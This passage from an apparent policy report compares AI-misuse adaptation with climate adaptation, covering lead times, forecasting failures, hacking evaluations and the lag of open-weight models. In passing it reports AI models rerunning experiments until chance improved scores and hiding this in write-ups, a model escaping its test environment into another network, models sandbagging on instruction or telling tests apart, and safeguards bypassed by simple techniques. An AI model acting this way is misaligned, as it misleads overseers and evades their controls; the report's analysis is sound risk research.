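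The report attributes the shortage to the fact that many people share the benefits of resilience, so no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it. In climate policy, this problem affects mitigation more than adaptation. Some AI measures, such as a bank's new security check, mainly protect whoever pays for them, as a flood defence does. But a synthetic DNA maker that screens its orders for dangerous sequences protects everyone and bears the cost itself, so governments may have to fund or require measures like this.

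Resilience is also hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* separates a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope just after a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. It uses proxies for each, such as stocks of medicines, or the number of people using the programming site GitHub as a proxy for cybersecurity professionals. A trial on Australia found gaps, including in medical stockpiles and in checks on purchases of dangerous materials. But without an agreed standard or scores for other countries, nobody could say whether Australia was resilient enough, whereas a coastal engineer can check whether a sea wall is high enough for a given tide.

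### Measures on both sides of the line

Some measures don't fit neatly into either half of the framework. One is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before making it widely available. Bernardi and colleagues list it as a capability-modifying intervention because it controls who has the model, but they later recommend it as a way to give society more time to adapt. Labels that mark content as AI-generated are even harder to classify. A developer can build a model whose output is easy to recognise, or add labels when it provides access, and voters can then use the labels to defend themselves against fakes.

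Climate policy has the same trouble classifying measures. Planting coastal forest in Bangladesh is both mitigation and adaptation, because the trees remove carbon dioxide from the air and weaken storm surges. Planners don't need to choose a label before planting them. Likewise, a developer deciding on a staged release needs to know how long it will delay misuse and what others will do in that time, whether the release is called mitigation or adaptation.

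Labels matter when people add up budgets or assign responsibility. For instance, how far current work favours restriction over adaptation depends partly on how one classifies borderline measures. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) worry that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use it to promote their charitable work and to argue against regulation. This use can make the spread of AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. Simons and colleagues therefore propose judging companies on what they do for other people's resilience, such as giving customers tools to spot failures early.

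### Differences that change policy

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay on the site Second Thoughts, defends the comparison by arguing that in each case one cause drives many different harms. Greenhouse gases drive heatwaves, droughts and rising seas, while growing AI capability drives misinformation, job losses and possible catastrophes. The similarity is real, but AI capability is much less uniform than greenhouse gas emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government can tax all of it and let emitters decide where to cut. Making AI models worse at chemistry does nothing about fake videos, so restrictions on AI have to target specific capabilities.

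Emissions are also a by-product. A household wants light and heat, whether they come from wind or coal, so climate policy can aim to eliminate nearly all emissions and keep the benefits. With AI, the capability is usually what the customer is paying for. A security firm buys a model because it can find flaws in software, and the same ability makes the model useful to a thief. Most capabilities have no substitute that provides the benefit without the risk, and there is no case for trying to eliminate them. One exception is the ability to turn photographs of real people into nude images, for which hardly anyone has a legitimate use. The *Singapore Consensus* treats removing such abilities from models as a research priority.

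*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is a forerunner of the framework and shares one author with it. Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions, despite this drawback, when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Since adaptation is one of the other measures, the case for restricting a capability depends on how well society can cope with it, and has to be revised as that changes.

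The middle of the chain also differs, because carbon dioxide warms the planet without anyone deciding to use it, while a model does harm only when somebody runs it. Avoidance therefore has no close counterpart in climate adaptation, since it can work by deterring people, such as fraudsters, and a storm can't be deterred. AI policy can use tools that flood planners lack, such as criminal law and sanctions. These tools are weakest against people who do not fear punishment, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do.

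Human attackers also respond to defences, unlike the weather. US officials met this problem when they tried to compare terrorism with natural disasters. They often estimated risk by multiplying the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage if it does (consequence). The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found this formula inadequate for terrorism, because the three quantities are not independent. It found only the department's analysis of natural disasters good enough to base decisions on.

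Suppose a gang plans to attack one of two hospitals. A successful attack on either costs £10 million, and attacks succeed half the time, so the expected loss is £5 million. One hospital then improves its security until attacks there succeed only one time in ten. If the gang still chose between them at random, as a storm in effect does, the expected loss in millions of pounds would fall to

(½ × 0.1 × 10) + (½ × 0.5 × 10) = 3.

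But if the gang learns of the improvement, it attacks the other hospital every time, and the expected loss returns to £5 million. The better-protected hospital gains entirely at its neighbour's expense. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) describes the same effect between countries, where terrorists switch from a well-protected country to a less protected one. Policymakers dealing with AI misuse therefore have to consider the weakest targets as well as the average, and a hospital's own figures can't show whether its spending has made hospitals safer overall.

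Attackers can also find ways around a defence. London's planners know what water level the present walls can withstand, so they can set a trigger for the next measure. But a fraudster can keep rewriting a message until it passes a spam filter, so the filter may fail even if fraudsters' models have not improved. With no fixed threshold to wait for, defenders need to keep testing their measures.

Deliberate attackers are not always harder to stop, though. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) modelled ten cities with very unequal expected losses and scored how much it helped to defend some of them. The score averaged 53% against an attacker who chose the most valuable undefended city, but less than 9% against random attacks. Random attacks mostly hit undefended places, while a calculating attacker goes for the most valuable targets, so defenders know where to concentrate.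 The result suggests that protecting a few vital targets, such as the control systems of a power grid, may work well even against skilled attackers. It is less encouraging for fraud against millions of households, because the targets are so similar. None of this applies to accidents, such as a medical chatbot's mistakes, because nobody is choosing the targets.

The models that cause harm can also help prevent it, as when defenders use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Withholding a model from everyone also withholds it from defenders, so policymakers have to decide who gets it first as well as whether to allow it. But building AI for defence is not necessarily a no-regret measure. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers, and cites a study suggesting that biological attack already has the advantage over defence and that AI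 may increase that advantage.

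## When the warning comes: uneven capability and the start of the lead time

A warning starts the lead time only if it identifies the harm to expect and reaches someone who can act on it. A hospital's IT manager can do nothing with the news that AI models are improving, but if she hears that a model can find flaws in the software that runs the hospital's scanners, she knows which machines to check. Even a specific warning is little use to people who have no way to act on it, as happened in the 1970 cyclone in what is now Bangladesh.

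In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the period between knowing what a frontier model can do and that capability becoming widely available. The buffer starts when someone can clearly forecast the capability, so better forecasting lengthens it, as does slower spread.

### Four possible starting points

A planner could start preparing in response to a trend forecast, a developer's internal test, a public release or the first observed misuse. The automated discovery of software flaws shows how much notice each gives. Nearly all software contains mistakes, some of which let intruders in.

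The earliest warning came from trends. In August 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the semi-final a year later, the teams' systems found 37% of the flaws the organisers had planted, and in the final, in August 2025, they found 77%. Anyone who followed the contest could see where the technology was heading, but could not tell from the results when criminals would have it.

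The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. It rates each hacking task by how long a human expert would need, then finds the longest tasks that models can complete. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those tasks went from taking an expert under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

A date extrapolated from such a curve can be more than a year too late. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An eight-hour task is 30 times as long, which is just under five doublings. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would put eight-hour tasks within reach around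 the end of 2028. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which moves the date up to about August 2027. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI did not make this extrapolation and warns that its curve is not a prediction. Six tasks are also a small sample. Still, a planner who relied on the November estimate would have been wrong by more than two years.

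An internal test lets a developer observe what a model can do, rather than extrapolate, before most people can use it. The most useful results identify a harm and who might cause it. Toner's example is OpenAI's statement, in its safety documentation for a research tool, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But a developer may keep the result private until release, so people outside the company may get no warning before then.

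The test also can't show how soon competitors will catch up. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Defenders who relied on that estimate had only a few weeks, because by the end of the same month AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in three.

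Public release informs defenders and attackers at the same time, and sometimes the important test result comes even later. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by 9 October, when *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) discussed it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the model could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The public learned of this ability at least seven weeks after the release. The delay may have done little damage, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, which ordinary customers would still face. It would have mattered more with an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

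A release date can also be misleading because the model may keep improving after it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the version AISI first tested.

Observed misuse is the most convincing warning, but it comes too late for the first victims. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, lists several cases. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network, though this was an accident rather than misuse. By mid-August, suspected Chinese operators had reportedly used autonomous tools against government bodies in an Asian country.

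The notice periods in the table run to the end of April 2026, when a second company had a model that could complete the 32-step attack. From then on, no single developer could control access to that ability.

| Starting point | Event | Notice | What defenders could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from trends | DARPA's final, August 2025 | About eight months | Machines find many flaws; no date for attacks |
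| Observed misuse | Anthropic's report on espionage, autumn 2025 | About half a year | Spies already leave most of the work to AI |
| Internal test | Announcement of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A few weeks | One model can run a whole simulated attack |
| Public release | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None | A competitor's model can do it too |

The misuse came months before any model passed the test. The test required a model to complete the attack alone, but the spies could step in at critical moments. The warning from a test of what AI can do unaided may therefore come too late if the harm requires only a capable model and a person to help with the difficult parts.

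### Uneven capability

A model may exceed experts at one task and fail at another that seems closely related, so planners can't rely on one general index to show which harms are near. In biology, AISI found that the best models up to October 2025 outscored people with doctorates by as much as 60% on open-ended questions. The same generation struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use. The models could find the right pieces in a database but failed at steps such as joining them in the right order.

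The gap persists in newer models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. In programming, according to the evaluation group METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automated test.

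These results suggest that AI will replace employees more slowly than test scores imply, but they are less reassuring about crime. An employer needs reliable work that colleagues can build on, while a hacker needs only one way into a system, however untidy the code is or how many earlier attempts failed. A model can therefore do an employee's job poorly and still be dangerous when used to break into computer systems, so planners need evidence about the particular harm they are preparing for.

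Pretraining loss, the broadest measure of progress, illustrates the difficulty. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for developers. The figures cover 13 models and use OpenAI's own code as the test text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used them to calculate for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

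Lead times depend heavily on how long this will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog of research being used, and the old pace could return. The explanation fits what OpenAI has said about its spring model, but a few months of data are not enough to confirm it. Planners should at least allow for the faster rate, because the speed-up came without warning even if a backlog caused it.

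Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we could not predict which harm comes next. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's contribution to the discussion, confirms that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not cover this later stage.

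Reinforcement learning may partly predict the order in which abilities appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of progress and found no acceleration in one, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not concentrated on that setting. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have advanced on research tasks where results are easy to check. If this pattern holds, abilities that a computer can score easily should generally come early. Hacking is one of them, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Laboratory biology is slower and more expensive to check. This is a reason to prepare for some harms sooner than others, though it doesn't show when they will arrive.

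AI research is a special case, because systems that could do it alone might shorten the lead time for everything else. Owen and Bye report a direct test by Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked for a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they mostly concealed this in their write-ups. Two newer models probably already knew the published technique but still failed to match it.

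The result is compatible with METR's finding that loss is falling faster, because human researchers can use AI to speed up their work long before AI can do the work alone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR has estimated that AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast. A planner who waited for full automation before shortening the expected lead times would shorten them too late. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and intend to repeat the test as an early warning.

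### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave an 8.6% chance that this would happen by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, but a planner who had followed either group would have treated the event as unlikely.

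Both examples concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how far forecasters underestimate progress elsewhere. But forecasters have recently underestimated progress in software security too. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time AISI used it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports the UK's AI minister as saying that nobody had expected this until 2027. AISI had thought the test would last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI specialises in testing frontier models and often sees them before release, so other organisations are unlikely to predict progress better.

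### Planning without a date

Fortunately, many decisions don't need a date. Suppose a protective measure costs C and brings a benefit of B even if no AI attack ever comes. If an attack does come, the measure avoids a further loss of L. With a probability p of an attack during the measure's lifetime, the measure is worth buying when

B + pL > C.

If B alone exceeds C, the measure is no-regret, meaning it is worth taking whatever the forecast. For example, a water company might spend £300,000 on installing security updates faster and save £350,000 in damage from ordinary hackers. Replacing its old control systems might cost £2 million, bring £500,000 in ordinary benefits and prevent a £10 million loss if an AI attack occurred. The replacement is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 15%. Judging whether the chance is above 15% is much easier than predicting the year of an attack.

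Much of the official advice on AI and hacking is no-regret. AISI advises investing in basic security now. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing updates within hours. Disconnecting a forgotten server has almost no downside and also keeps out human hackers. Updating within hours is less clearly no-regret, because a hasty update can itself do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

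Toner lists further candidate measures against hacking and biological attack, while noting that she is not an expert in either field. The measures against hacking include training for the operators of essential services and plans for recovering from a large attack. Those against biological attack include disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many strains of flu. The biological measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth considering however AI develops. Their cost still matters, since masks expire and a vaccine programme can fail.

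For expensive measures that only AI would justify, planners could borrow the trigger values of the Thames plan and begin work when a measured capability reaches a set level. London's formula assumes that the sea rises at a steady rate. Task length has grown by doubling, so the trigger has to be much further below the danger level. If danger begins at a task length X, the length doubles every d months and the measure takes T months to put in place, work must begin when the length reaches

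X / 2^(T/d).

Suppose a power company would be in danger once models can reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and it needs a year to isolate its control systems. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, the company should start when models reach tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the company should start at about 1 hour 20 minutes. If it doubles every two months, the company should start at seven and a half minutes, a length models had already passed by September 2025.

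The formula is simple, but the inputs are much worse than London's. Nobody knows what task length would endanger a real power company. AISI's simulated networks have had no human defenders, and it says its results don't show how models would fare against real, defended systems. AISI also keeps running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. The longest task in its main set takes an expert 12 hours, and recent models succeed so often that AISI can calculate a task length for them only by limiting how much text they may process. Building harder tests takes time too. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, longer than its February estimate of the doubling time.

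The score can also be misleadingly low. AISI's limit is 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), but it allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks and thinks that more would still help. AISI also found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, though by 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's notes found that recent models were getting better at telling tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looked fake. A planner should therefore be slower to take a low score as reassurance than to take a high one as a warning.

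Developers already use thresholds for their own safety decisions. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in detail, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came, so they cannot use the threshold to time their own preparations.

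Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and the evaluators reasonably conclude that the small improvement has not made a decisive difference. But at some point somebody will work out how to get round the models' remaining weaknesses, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Toner raises the possibility that a new technique, without any new model, could suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking. The warning would then come after the capability had spread, leaving almost no lead time.

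Zero Energy shows how abrupt the change can look even in a careful test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the next models AISI reported on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. A trigger set at "solves the test" would have given no notice. Scoring partial progress helps. AISI does this in its older simulated attack by counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes. Testers could also let a skilled person help the model, since the first misuse may come from a person and a model working together, and could retest old models when new techniques appear. These changes would make a surprise less likely, but protection against harms where a surprise would be intolerable has to be in place before any trigger is reached.

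AI developers could in principle hold capability at a trigger level while others prepare, which London can't do with the sea while it builds a wall. Pachocki has proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which each developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This capability-modifying intervention is meant to keep AI under control, but a pause would also give hospitals time to update their software. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining alone. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the pause to find better training methods. A planner who watched only the loss would then see no change while the models became more capable.

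## How long a capability takes to become widely available

Lead time is the time defenders have before people who would do harm can get a capability. Many criminals have to wait until an open-weight model can do what a frontier model already does, so lead time is roughly the lag between the two. Most estimates from 2026 put that lag between two and ten months.

### Why restrictions on a fixed capability wear out

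Toner made her argument in 2025, in reply to people who wanted to keep dangerous AI from spreading at all. Her main example was a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into models. She agreed that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release an engineered virus, that plenty of people would try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. But she thought a serious attempt to keep such models from everyone indefinitely would fail, and would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

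Like Bernardi and colleagues, she points to the falling cost of matching an existing model. She contrasts this with the cost of training each year's best model, which keeps rising, mainly because developers use more computing power.

Latecomers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models that foreign developers distil without permission lack the original's full performance but look comparable on some tests, at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026) quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies that such models are no longer always inferior, giving the hacking skills of GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, as an example.

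Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors at first only have to watch a few large plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections get more intrusive and work less well. In her view AI develops this way, though real nuclear technology did not. She wrote that a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes a shorter estimate, from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

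Toner therefore separates policies that concern whichever models are best at the time (frontier targets) from policies that concern one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid (fixed-capability targets). Export controls on chips may work for a frontier target, because a leading developer needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and few organisations can hide a purchase that size. They are useless for stopping somebody from setting up eight chips in a basement. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can bring down a power grid stays just as dangerous after better models appear.

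Some people object that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner partly agrees, but she treats this advantage as one part of adaptation, not a reason to stop models from spreading. The newest model may write an excellent patch for a flaw in hospital software, but the patch protects only the hospitals that install it.

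A restriction can still delay the spread of a fixed capability, and defenders can use the delay. Toner would extend her adaptation buffer at both ends. She supports limited restrictions to make it end later, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She wants clearer forecasts of specific dangers to make it start earlier, and she praises companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons.

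If a developer can tell in March that its models will soon be able to sabotage water-treatment plants, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears in December, the buffer is nine months. Using a better test to predict this in January would add two months, and delaying the open-weight release until the following March would add three.

Toner accepts that this may not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, perhaps alongside economic disruption and international conflict, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even with a single threat, the buffer could be too short, or the changes needed could be too hard to make in time, such as overhauling security at every power company. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and leaves out the risk that AI systems take control. Others dispute whether buffers justify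 giving up on stricter controls.

### Measuring the lag

A defender's plans depend on how many months a capability takes to become widely available, though Toner's argument does not require a particular number. Most researchers measure this lag by taking an open-weight model and finding when the best closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, was about as good. They differ over what counts as "about as good" and when the lag ends.

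For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI tracked the best closed and best open-weight scores on its capabilities index and measured how long the open-weight score took to match the closed one. It ignored differences too small to be statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch AI counted it as matching GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's release.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It redrew its test results at random many times, recalculated the scores, and treated the two models as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag is two months longer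 if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations. AISI also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking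 skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the same model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It borrowed a method that psychologists use for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks, then scales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI can also estimate how a model would have done on a whole test from its results on only some of the questions.

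The newest estimate for hacking concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry made it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's index limited to hacking.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
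| UK AISI, earlier internal tests | Hacking, open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

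These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, but its method had changed, and the 90% range around the first estimate was 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the second. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. The lag also fluctuates because it depends on a handful of releases. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, briefly reducing the lag to zero.

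### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The figure at release matters more for defenders, because attackers can use the model from then on.

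This may also explain why Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is larger than most of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as the time gap between "today's" best open-weight model and the closed models it matches, which suggests that the gap was measured to October rather than to GLM-5.3's release date.

The choice of test matters at least as much. In 2026, independent researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open-weight model passed the same score, usually checking at steps of five percentage points. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It had been growing in both groups since January 2025, the opposite of what AISI found for hacking.

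The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public ones or let test questions slip into the training data. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

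Two problems with the private tests could exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. Developers of closed models may also have had some access to a few of the tests.

Old tests can completely hide the gap between open-weight and closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks should be used to judge every model, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Once all good models score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them. In one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. In a much harder test, where models try to turn known flaws in a web browser's engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5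 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. An average over many easy tests would understate the gap in the skill that worries defenders.

The lag also varies by skill. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. Planners concerned about hacking should therefore use the hacking figures. Nobody has published comparable figures for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

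### What the lag leaves out

Developers sometimes keep their best models private for safety or business reasons, so the true frontier can be ahead of the one researchers measure. Suppose a company has a model working in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. Researchers would measure a lag of four months, although the real lag is eight. The extra four months help defenders only if the company tells them in January what the model can do, or lets them use it.

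Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave to selected defenders, who used their head start to look for flaws in important software. Forecasts overestimated how long this head start would last. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox noted that open-weight models usually catch up within a few months but thought one to two years was more realistic in this case. AISI said in July that it had just measured a shorter lag, but that this did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the spring's sudden jump in capability.

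By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had largely caught up with Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of a rival's model, but Barry's index also suggests that GLM-5.3 had caught up. Its lag of six to seven months, counted back from mid-October, gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, close to the announcement of Mythos Preview.

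The buffer for this capability was therefore about five months, and possibly a little less, since Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August. Toner's proposal worked in one sense, because defenders had a specific warning and a few months to act on it. But anyone who had planned for a year, Fox's shorter estimate, would have been less than halfway through that time when the buffer ended.

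The buffer can be even shorter when a model is used with a harness, a program that manages the model by, for instance, dividing a job into steps, passing it tools and checking the results. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos, a security engineer, used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, older models that anyone could already buy, to reproduce findings from Mythos Preview. That part of the capability had hardly any buffer. AISI later rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so a good harness might have brought an open-weight model fairly close to Mythos Preview by June. Comparisons between models can miss this effect because CAISI uses a simple standard set-up and AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

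How widely available a capability is depends on price as well as access. According to AISI, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### When threats overlap

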